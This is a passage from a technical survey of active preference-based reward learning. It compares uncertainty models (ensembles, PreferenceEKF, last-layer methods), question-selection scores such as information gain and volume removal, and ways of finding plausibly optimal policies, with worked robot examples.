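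Experiments show related problems. A model should become less certain in a gap between two groups of data points, but *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) found that a last-layer model with 20 features never did so when trained with regularization, and did so only inconsistently without it. In a film-recommendation task, Duran-Martin and colleagues found that a last-layer model did worse with a second hidden layer, which they attributed to overfitting in the layers that carried no uncertainty. The quality of the features matters too. In *RewardUQ*, methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences.

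### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same answers from different random starting weights, sometimes with the answers resampled for each network. The agent treats each network as one sample from the posterior. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. Dropout produces samples from a single network by switching off random units during both training and prediction, so that repeated passes give different returns.

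Disagreement between the sampled networks is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more answers would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however many answers were collected, as when an expert wavers between two equally good clips. If every network predicts a 50% chance that the expert will prefer the first clip, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the question is useless. If half the networks predict 0% and half predict 100%, the answer will show which half is wrong.

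Disagreement between the networks' raw rewards can be misleading, however, because comparisons can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward. If two networks agree on every comparison but one gives every state 5 more reward than the other, the standard deviation of their rewards is still about 3.5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. An agent can also avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the difference in reward between clips of equal length.

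Errors that all the networks share are harder to deal with. The spread between networks reflects only the errors that differ between them, so adding networks doesn't reveal the shared ones. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. When the learner picked 4,096 comparisons to label, each from 16 random candidates, picking by disagreement did no better than picking at random. They then replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose answer probabilities they knew, to measure the ensemble's true error. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's disagreement was at most 0.36.

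Gleave and Irving suspected that the networks were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. Its reward models that shared a pretraining run overrated the same outputs, while separately pretrained models scored those outputs much lower. Small networks trained from scratch, as in most robotics experiments, have no shared pretraining, but they still share their data and usually their architecture. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) lists both as sources of shared errors.

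Ensembles are also slow to update. After each answer, the agent has to retrain every network on all the answers so far, because a network trained only on the newest answer tends to lose what it learned from the earlier ones. Researchers therefore often use only five networks, a very small sample from the posterior.

### A Kalman filter in a subspace

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF avoids the retraining. A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity by keeping a Gaussian belief about it and updating that belief after each noisy measurement. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles measurements that depend non-linearly on the hidden quantity by using a straight-line approximation around the current mean. In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantity is the network's weights and each measurement is an answer from the expert.

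A filter over all the weights would need the full covariance matrix. Duran-Martin and colleagues had found a way around this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees only the reward of that option. They let the weights vary only within a low-dimensional subspace, and found that about a hundred dimensions could be enough for a network with a million weights. PreferenceEKF applies the idea to comparisons:

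1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), saving 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main directions in which the snapshots vary. These become the 200 columns of a matrix $A$, and the last snapshot becomes a fixed offset $\theta_*$. From here on, the weights must have the form $\theta = \theta_* + Az$.
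3. Start with a Gaussian belief over $z$, centred on zero.
4. Draw 100 values of $z$, turn each into a complete network, and use the predictions of these networks to score candidate questions by information gain.
5. Update the belief over $z$ with the expert's answer and return to step 4.

*Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) explains that snapshots are a good source of directions because SGD passes through networks that make meaningfully different predictions, and recording its path takes little extra computation. When Zhou and Biyik used the popular optimiser Adam instead, PreferenceEKF performed poorly, possibly because Adam's snapshots vary less.

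For the update, let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of $z$, and $\hat p$ the predicted chance, at the mean, that the expert prefers the first clip. Let $h$ be the gradient of $\hat p$ with respect to $z$, $v$ the noise variance, and $y$ the answer, coded as 1 or 0. Treating the answer as a single number, the update is

$$\mu^{\text{new}} = \mu + \Sigma h\, \frac{y - \hat p}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}, \qquad \Sigma^{\text{new}} = \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma h\, h^\top \Sigma}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}$$

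This has the same form as the GP update, with $h$ in place of the query's weights. Before each update, the filter adds a little variance in every direction so that new answers can still change the estimate. The covariance has 40,000 entries, and $A$ has about a million for the network with 17 inputs. The filter needs to process each answer only once.

The noise variance $v$ is hard to choose. Zhou and Biyik set it to 0.07 and describe it as protection against overconfident updates. But a yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, so the filter gives such an answer the weight of about three and a half answers. It gives an answer too little weight only when $\hat p$ is above 0.92 or below 0.08. They report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. Some made the model overfit after a few questions, and others stopped it from learning. They could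 try many settings on simulated experts, but someone with sixty answers from one person has little data to tune on.

A fixed subspace can also leave out some weights. If one input, such as a contact sensor, stays at zero throughout the warm-up clips, the weights leading out of it receive no gradient and never move, so their rows in $A$ contain only zeros. These weights keep their random starting values however many answers follow, and the agent has no uncertainty about them. Random directions, which Zhou and Biyik also tested, involve every weight but still allow only 200 independent changes. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks from streaming data* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) avoids a fixed subspace by approximating the inverse covariance of all the weights with a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one, so the computation per step grows only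 linearly with the number of weights.

### What the filter achieved

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on twelve tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories of simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Simulated experts answered 60 comparisons of 50-step clips and got roughly 5% to 15% wrong. Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF against an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling of the last layer. They scored each model on how well it predicted answers to 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the course of learning and normalised.

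| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of asking at random | Lead of PreferenceEKF, both choosing |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF learned more from its answers than three of the four alternatives and about as much as last-layer MCMC. But it gained almost nothing from choosing its questions rather than asking random ones. By these figures, PreferenceEKF with random questions did about 0.04 better than an ensemble that chose its own. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from how it represents and updates the belief. Part of the advantage was there before the first question, when PreferenceEKF often predicted much better than the others, perhaps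 because it overfitted less to the eight warm-up comparisons.

PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used five samples, so its lead was not simply due to drawing more. It also did best with random directions and no warm-up data. In the ablation on a single task, SVD directions did better than random ones in small subspaces, but random ones matched or beat them as the dimension grew.

The gain in speed was clearer. With chosen questions, a PreferenceEKF run took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer MCMC. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. Much of the gain comes from not retraining on old answers. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, those that relied on gradient descent failed to learn, while last-layer MCMC still did well but remained slower than PreferenceEKF.

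For V-D4RL, which replaces the state readings with camera images, Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 150 labelled comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter only on the layers above it, so the method had both a fixed subspace and frozen features. It matched an ensemble on three tasks and beat dropout, but choosing questions helped on only some tasks. With labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the answers well or gained from choosing questions. They attribute this to annotators with different preferences, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

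They also trained policies offline, using only the recorded trajectories and the average reward of the sampled networks. All the methods produced similar policies, which did as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. So predicting the expert's answers better did not visibly improve behaviour. Offline training is a weak test of this, because an algorithm trained on expert recordings can copy the recorded behaviour with little influence from the reward.

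### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions come true. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighting each bin by its size. If 80 of 100 predictions made at 90% come true, that bin has a gap of 0.1. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also rewards decisive predictions. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble that chose its questions.

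Neither score measures whether the agent can identify the questions worth asking. Both depend only on the average prediction, so they can't distinguish networks that all predict 50% from networks split between 0% and 100%. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, the average predictions were well calibrated, but the networks' disagreement was a poor guide to their errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that training on answers that record only a choice also worsens calibration, because a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%.

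These errors carry over into a rule for picking questions because it computes every score from the posterior. The rule can also amplify them by picking the highest-scoring question from a large pool, which held 150,000 comparisons in Zhou and Biyik's experiments. If the posterior overstates the uncertainty in some region, the agent wastes a question there, though the answer may correct the mistake. The mistake can persist in regions where the posterior understates the uncertainty, because the agent doesn't ask about them. Random questions don't depend on the posterior and will sometimes fall in those regions, which helps explain why they are so hard to beat when the posterior is poor.

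## Which question teaches most about the reward?

Once the agent has a posterior, the standard way to score a candidate question is by its information gain about the reward parameters $w$:

$$I(w; y \mid q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(w \mid y, q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the expert's answer, and every probability comes from the current posterior. The idea is much older than reward learning. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) calls it a well-known strategy in Bayesian experimental design, the use of Bayesian statistics to choose which measurements to take, and cites work by Lindley from 1956 and MacKay from 1992.

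In this form the score is very slow to compute. The agent would have to compute a new posterior and its entropy for every possible answer to every candidate question. With 500,000 candidate comparisons, that means a million posteriors per round. Entropy is also hard to estimate from samples when $w$ has many dimensions.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by using the form of information gain that needs only entropies of the answer. It follows from Bayes' rule:

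$$\frac{P(w \mid y, q)}{P(w)} = \frac{P(y \mid w, q)}{P(y \mid q)}$$

Information gain is the average logarithm of the left side, so it is also the average logarithm of the right side:

$$I(w; y \mid q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w, q)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, and the second is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the reward function, because the expert makes mistakes. For a comparison, both are entropies of a two-way choice, and the agent can compute them from its current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). A question scores highly when the reward functions in the posterior each predict a definite answer but those answers differ.

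### Four questions for the warehouse robot

Suppose again that the warehouse robot assigns equal probability to the loading bay being worth 9 or 6, and that the expert follows the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1. The robot can ask the expert to compare shuttling with staying in the workshop. It can also ask the expert to compare two short clips, where each clip's return is the plain sum of its rewards. It could pair "bay, dock, bay" with three steps in the workshop, or "dock, bay" with "bay, dock", which contain the same states in a different order. It can also ask whether the workshop is better than the dock, both of which have known rewards.

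| Comparison | Lead of the first option if the bay is worth 9 | Lead if it is worth 6 | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once the reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle or stay | 1 | −1 | 1 bit | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Bay, dock, bay or three workshop steps | 3 | −3 | 1 bit | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Dock, bay or bay, dock | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0 |
| Workshop or dock | 7 | 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 | 0 |

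The robot gives each answer to the first three questions a 50% chance, but it would learn much more from some of these questions than from others. An answer to the second question changes the odds between 9 and 6 by a factor of 20, as much as three matching answers to the first. The expert is equally likely to give either answer to the third question whatever the bay is worth, so the robot learns nothing about the bay's value from it. The expert can answer the last question very easily, but the robot already knows what the answer will be.

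The score treats all uncertainty about $w$ alike, whether or not it affects the robot's behaviour, which Ellis and colleagues consider wasteful.

### Computing the score

With a linear reward, the agent has samples $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues replace both averages with averages over these samples:

$$I(w; y \mid q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_y \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid q, w_m)\, \log_2 \frac{M\, P(y \mid q, w_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(y \mid q, w_{m'})}$$

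To score a comparison, the agent computes the probability of each answer under every sample. It averages these probabilities across the samples and takes the entropy of the result, then subtracts the average of the entropies for each sample. The agent reuses the same 100 samples for all 500,000 candidates, so it runs the slow sampling algorithm only once per round. Zhou and Biyik use this estimator unchanged for neural networks.

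A GP with linear reward queries needs no samples. The predicted response has variance $c^\top \Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2$, of which only the noise $\sigma_n^2$ would remain if the agent knew the rewards. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on the logarithm of its variance, which gives

$$I(r; y \mid q) = \frac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{c^\top \Sigma\, c}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

If the noise is the same for every question, the agent can ask the question whose response has the largest predicted variance. If a state's reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, rating that state gives 1.16 bits of information.

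These results depend on the assumption of equal noise. The formula gives 4.32 bits for rating a clip of 100 independent states because it assumes the expert can report the sum of 100 rewards as accurately as a single reward. It gives 1.58 bits for comparing two independent states, more than the maximum of 1, because it treats the expert's choice as a measurement of the difference in reward.

Houlsby and colleagues give a formula that keeps the answer binary. It uses the probit model, with returns scaled so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. If the difference in return between the two options has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then

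$$I \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2 + C^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(s^2 + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. With $\mu = 0$, the score is 0.28 bits for a variance of 1 and 0.67 for a variance of 9. With $\mu = 2$ and a variance of 1, it falls to 0.12, since the agent can already guess the answer.

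This formula is very accurate if the posterior is Gaussian, but the true posterior isn't. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information this loses on a medical classification dataset by comparing the chosen question with the best one available according to extensive sampling. The chosen question carried about 7% less information than the best one with expectation propagation, and about 40% less with the faster Laplace approximation. The loss may be different for comparisons of trajectories, but it is large enough that the extra questions needed with a faster approximation could easily outweigh the computing time it saves.

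### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues had used a different score in 2017. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of an answer $y$ lowers the total probability from 1 to $P(y \mid q)$, before the agent rescales it. The difference, $1 - P(y \mid q)$, is the volume that the answer removes. Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases. A later version averages over the answers instead:

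$$V(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\big(1 - P(y \mid q)\big) = 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid q)^2$$

For a comparison, both versions are highest when the agent gives each answer a 50% chance.

If the expert never makes mistakes, this is a good rule. Each answer then removes only reward functions that it contradicts. The second term of information gain is zero, so the two scores rank questions in the same order. If the expert can make mistakes, an answer also removes some volume from reward functions that agree with it. In the extreme case, the agent asks the expert to compare a trajectory with itself. Each answer has a 50% chance under every reward function, so it removes half the volume evenly and leaves the posterior unchanged after rescaling.

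Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher on volume removal than this one. In the table above, the first three questions would tie for the highest score. They argue that the method worked in practice because the optimisation is hard, so the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one.

Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for a person to judge. In the paper's example, a household robot is learning how fast it should reach for a plate and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, in order to split the possibilities in half.

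Houlsby and colleagues had found the same weakness in maximum entropy sampling, which picks the data point whose label is hardest to predict. It performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points because it ignores how much of the uncertainty is noise. It did as well as BALD on many real datasets, probably because those datasets contained little noise. Overall, BALD needed the fewest labels of the nine methods compared.

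### Easier questions, faster learning

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and had simulated experts answer questions from a pool of 500,000. In every task, they learned the weights faster with information gain, and the simulated experts made fewer mistakes on the questions it selected, especially the early ones.

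Adding the "About Equal" answer improved volume removal. A pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the highest score, because the expert is more likely to say "About Equal" than to choose either trajectory. Information gain still did better, and it also did better in a separate test on three of the tasks, where the agent searched the continuous space of trajectories instead of a pool.

These simulated experts followed exactly the answer model that the agent used to score its questions, which is the best case for information gain. The user study is a harder test because real people gave the answers. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information gain questions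 as easier to answer in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They said more often that they couldn't tell the options apart when the questions came from volume removal, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing. After answering the questions for those two tasks, people saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

Information gain favours easier questions because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in return, not because the formula has a separate term for ease. If the model instead assumed that people made mistakes equally often on all pairs that weren't exactly tied, the second term would be the same for all those pairs. Information gain would then rank them just as volume removal does, and would rate 4.9 against 5.1 metres per second as an excellent question.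 The agent can choose easy questions only if its model of the expert correctly predicts which ones are easy. Designers can adjust that model, as Merker and colleagues do by setting which features they expect a person to attend to.

### One question at a time

The agent normally picks the question that is best on its own, without considering what it will ask next. This approach, called greedy selection, can miss better combinations of questions. Suppose a robot assigns a 30% chance to its owner minding noise and, independently, a 30% chance to the owner minding mess. It can ask two questions, and the owner will answer both correctly. It can ask about noise, about mess, or whether the owner would accept a slower route that avoids both. The answer to the last question reveals only whether the owner minds at least one.

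The combined question has a 51% chance of a yes and gives almost 1 bit, while each separate question gives 0.88. A greedy robot therefore starts with the combined question. If the answer is no, it has learned everything. If the answer is yes, it asks about noise. These two questions give it 1.50 bits on average, whereas asking about noise and mess separately would have given 1.76.

Planning even two questions ahead is usually too slow. With 500,000 candidates, the agent would have to consider every possible second question after each answer to every first one, which makes 500 billion combinations. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large problems.

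In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues claimed that a greedy agent was guaranteed to gain at least 95% as much information as the best sequence of questions if it asked three times as many. The proof relied on submodularity, which here means that a question adds less information, on average, the more questions the agent has already asked. But if the agent chooses questions based on earlier answers, the guarantee requires this to hold whatever those answers were, a stronger property called adaptive submodularity. Information gain lacks this property, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in the 2020 journal version, where they wrote that the method has no such guarantee.

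The warehouse robot shows why. If it is 95% sure that the bay is worth 9, asking the expert to compare "shuttle" and "stay" is expected to give only 0.03 bits of information. If the expert unexpectedly prefers "stay", the robot becomes less sure, and asking the same question again is expected to give 0.07 bits. According to the journal version, we can infer little about learning from the older guarantee for volume removal, because it concerns the volume before rescaling.

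A GP with linear reward queries is an exception. Its variances don't depend on the answers, so with a fixed kernel and pool the agent could choose all its questions in advance without losing any information. Ordinary submodularity is therefore enough.

The same issue affects the rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop when even the best question scores below zero. Their proof that this is optimal assumes that any further questions are fixed in advance. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its owner has standard preferences. If the owner is unusual, 20 independent yes-or-no details are unknown, each equally likely to go either way. Every question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. Asking whether the owner is unusual gives only 0.47 bits, so the robot stops at once. But if it asked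 and the owner was unusual, it could then ask 20 questions worth a full bit each, for a net gain of 10 bits. Even with only a one in ten chance of this, asking would have given a net gain on average. In the paper's simulations, which used penalties tuned on other simulated users, the rule still stopped close to the best time.

### Asking in batches

Choosing each question separately also makes people wait. In another user study by Bıyık and colleagues, which used volume removal, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead generate ten questions at a time. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near-duplicates, so asking those works badly. The most successful method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions and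 repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar ones until ten are left.

This cut the average time per question from 79–189 seconds to 4–6 seconds. On the linear system, choosing questions one at a time still yielded the most learning per question, followed by successive elimination. On the lunar landing and tossing tasks, choosing one at a time did poorly, probably because its optimisation got stuck. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the speed comparison is not entirely fair, because the batch methods searched a pool of 500,000 prepared questions while the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of trajectories.

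### Where the candidates come from

An acquisition function can only pick the best of the questions it scores. The easiest source of questions is a fixed pool, such as pairs of recorded trajectories or trajectories made of random actions. Scoring a pool is fast and works for any kind of question. But random actions rarely produce purposeful behaviour in a long task, so a pool of such trajectories may contain no pair that isolates what the agent needs to learn. Lindner and colleagues also draw questions from the behaviour of the policy that currently looks best, or of several policies that may be optimal.

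Another approach is to synthesise each question. Sadigh and colleagues directly optimise the actions in both trajectories, subject to the physics of the system. In driving, their method learned faster than methods that did not synthesise questions or did not choose them actively. However, the optimisation is slow and can get stuck.

Recent studies don't show that synthesising questions is much better than choosing them from a good pool. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), which tunes the controller of a wheeled robot, the synthesis method did best in every experiment, but choosing from a pool always beat synthesising questions at random and sometimes nearly matched the full method. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tests both approaches on a controller that plans ahead by optimising a learned objective. Twenty comparisons chosen from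 a pool produced a controller that performed about as well as one trained on 280. The paper's synthesis method gave smaller peak control inputs but slightly worse results on the study's other measure.

The environment also limits what a question can reveal. If a delivery robot's map has no route where grass would save much time, no pair of routes on that map can show how much the customer minds grass. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, let the agent invent environments as well as trajectories. Their method, CRED, generates a question as follows:

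1. Propose an environment, for example by changing some cells from grass to gravel.
2. Draw reward weights from the posterior and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Train a policy for each of these weight vectors and record the trajectory it produces in that environment.
4. Compute the information gain for every pair of trajectories and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose a better environment, and repeat.

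CRED uses Bayesian optimisation to propose environments. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and tries environments whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with hundreds of variables, so for a gridworld with 225 cells, Tung and colleagues first train a neural network to describe each map with a few numbers.

The researchers tested CRED with ten simulated users. In the gridworld, the agent learned on one map how much a user minds brick, gravel, sand and grass, and was tested on three others. In the street task, it learned to weigh distance, time and slopes on an artificial network of nine junctions, and was tested on real street data from OpenStreetMap. The table shows how far the final policies' returns fell below the best possible on the test maps.

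| Source of trajectories | Gridworld | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average reward, with 25% random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same, with designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Policies for sampled rewards | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED (sampled rewards and designed environments) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Neither of CRED's two parts beat random actions when used alone. Tung and colleagues explain that random trajectories vary more in their features because they don't have to reach the goal. Policies for sampled rewards all pursue the goal, so on a fixed map they may take similar routes. When the agent can also change the map, it can look for one on which those policies behave differently.

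The gridworld result is stronger because CRED's advantage there was statistically significant against every other method. Its advantage on the streets was not, and random actions there came within a third of a percent of the best return. CRED also reached the true reward faster, within 15 questions compared with about 25 for random actions.

Asking fewer questions this way takes a lot of computing, because the agent trains several policies for every environment it considers. A later version, *CRED* (2026), can use a trajectory planner instead of reinforcement learning. The method also assumes that a user's weights are the same in every environment. Simulated users are built to satisfy this assumption, but a real customer might judge grass and gravel differently on an imaginary map than on their own street.

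## Which policies are plausibly optimal?

To avoid questions whose answers can't affect its behaviour, the agent needs to know which policies could still be optimal. A policy is plausibly optimal if it is the best policy for reward functions that still have some posterior probability.

### From rewards to policies

Every reward function has a best policy, so a probability distribution over reward functions implies one over best policies. Leaving ties aside, the probability that a policy $\pi$ is optimal is the total probability of the reward functions under which no other policy returns more:

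$$P(\pi^* = \pi \mid D) = P\big(G_r(\pi) \ge G_r(\pi') \text{ for all } \pi' \mid D\big)$$

Here $G_r(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the reward function $r$.

Suppose the warehouse robot now has a Gaussian belief about the loading bay's reward $b$, with mean 8.25 and standard deviation 1.5. "Shuttle" returns $2b/3 - 5$ more than "stay", so this difference has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. "Shuttle" is the best policy when $b$ is above 7.5, which has probability 0.69, and "stay" is best with probability 0.31.

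With more policies and more unknown rewards, each policy is best in its own region of the space of reward functions. The regions have flat sides because the difference in return between any two policies is linear in the rewards. Wilde and colleagues call these equivalence regions, and in earlier work they chose questions that would rule out as many regions as possible. A policy's probability of being optimal is the posterior probability of its region.

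The agent can't list these probabilities in a large problem because there are too many policies. A task with $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps has $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies (Kone and Jamieson, 2026, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*). One test problem in that paper has three actions, ten states and ten steps, which gives $3^{100}$ policies, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Many of these differ only in situations they never reach, and most are not optimal for any plausible reward, but the agent can't tell which ones could be optimal without searching. If the actions are continuous, there are infinitely many policies.

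### Five draws in place of a list

IDRL works with a small set of candidate policies instead. Lindner and colleagues generate it by Thompson sampling, named after William Thompson, who published the idea in 1933:

1. Draw a complete reward function from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for it, as if it were the true one.
3. Add that policy to the set.
4. Repeat until there have been five draws.

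Each draw produces a given policy with the probability that this policy is optimal, so the agent can sample from a distribution that it can't write down. The mean reward function can't replace these draws, because it would produce the same policy five times. The agent also has to draw the rewards of all states jointly. If it believes that all apples are worth the same but draws a separate value for each one, it may get a policy that isn't optimal for any reward function it considers possible.

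In the GP experiments, the agent normally draws a new set after every answer, since the old set reflects an outdated posterior. Redrawing less often saves computing time but makes the questions somewhat worse.

Training five policies from scratch after every answer would take far too long with deep reinforcement learning. The deep version of IDRL therefore keeps three candidate policies and updates them 100 times. At each update, it draws three new reward functions and trains each candidate on one of them for another 100,000 steps, continuing from its previous training. The whole method is still about four times slower than its competitors. The candidates are also only rough Thompson samples, because each has learned from a series of different reward functions and may not be fully trained on the latest one.

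### How often does a rival turn up?

A set of candidates is useful only if it contains at least two different policies. The table shows how often the warehouse robot's set meets this condition as the mean lead of "shuttle" grows, with the standard deviation fixed at 1. The last column gives the expected regret if the robot stops asking and chooses "shuttle".

| Mean lead of "shuttle" | Chance that it is best | Both policies in three draws | Both in five draws | Both in twenty draws | Expected regret |
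|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.84 | >0.99 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.008 |

With a mean lead of 2, five draws usually produce "shuttle" five times. The sampled policies then don't differ in return, so every question scores zero and the agent chooses one arbitrarily. In this example that hardly matters, because the robot has little left to gain. The agent also redraws the policies each round, so if the posterior did not change for ten rounds, "stay" would appear in at least one of the ten sets with probability 0.68.

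Leaving out a policy that is unlikely to be best matters more when that policy could be far better than the current favourite. Thompson sampling draws each policy with the probability that it is best, regardless of how much better it might be. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of returning 100 more than the current favourite and is otherwise slightly worse. Ignoring it has an expected regret of 1, five times the largest figure in the table, yet 95% of five-draw sets don't contain it.

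Kone and Jamieson avoid sets that contain no rival to the policy that currently looks best. Their agent draws complete decision processes from the posterior until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. If it finds none within a fixed number of draws, it stops learning and recommends its current policy. The agent learns about rewards and transitions by acting, without an expert, but this method of finding a rival would also work when learning from an expert.

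For the warehouse robot, this would take 3 draws on average with a mean lead of 0.5, and 44 with a mean lead of 2. Kone and Jamieson widen the posterior before drawing from it, which makes rivals easier to find. Doubling the standard deviation would cut the 44 draws to about 6. The agent can check each draw quickly in a small problem with a table of states, but even 6 checks would take a lot of computation if each one meant training a neural network.

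### Other definitions of plausible

A common alternative in theoretical work is to keep every policy that the evidence has not ruled out. With a Gaussian belief, the agent could drop a policy once some rival's estimated lead over it exceeds a fixed number of standard deviations. When "stay" trails by a mean of 2, a limit of three standard deviations would always keep it, whereas five Thompson draws include it only 11% of the time. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) uses a similar test for comparisons. It keeps a policy if the predicted chance that the policy is preferred to each rival, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least one half.

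Because this test compares policies in pairs, it can keep a policy that is never the best. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a guest wants tea or coffee, and considers both equally likely. Bringing the right drink gives a reward of 10, and bringing the wrong one gives 0. Bringing both on an awkward tray gives 3 either way. The tray beats tea if the guest wants coffee, and beats coffee if the guest wants tea, so no single policy rules it out. But it is never the best choice, so Thompson sampling would never produce it.

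Comparing every pair of policies is also impractical. According to Kone and Jamieson, elimination methods often have to enumerate all deterministic policies. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists the algorithm from *Human-in-the-loop* as having no practical implementation.

In its theory, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes the tray. A confidence set contains the return functions whose predictions on past comparisons are close enough to the best fit. A policy is a candidate only if it is optimal for at least one function in that set, with cautious estimates where the recorded data are thin. The working algorithm trains several value functions, which estimate future return, and looks for pairs of recorded trajectories on which they disagree. It doesn't construct the set of candidate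 policies.

The main risk with confidence sets is choosing the wrong width. If the set is too wide, the agent can eliminate almost no policies, and if it is too narrow, the agent may discard the best one. The regret guarantee in *Dueling RL* (2021) requires the set to contain the optimal policy at every step. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) depends on this even more, because it builds a set from offline data before asking any questions and then only compares policies from that set, so later answers cannot restore a policy that the offline data wrongly excluded.

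Another possible definition allows for policies that are almost optimal. The agent would keep $\pi$ if

$$P\big(G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge p$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss it is willing to tolerate. With a mean lead of 2, "stay" is within 0.5 of the best return with probability 0.07, so a threshold of $p = 0.05$ would keep it. Pace and colleagues and Kone and Jamieson apply standards of this kind to the final policy, where the required probability is high. At $p = 0.95$ the set would contain only policies that are probably good enough already, which is of little help in finding live rivals.

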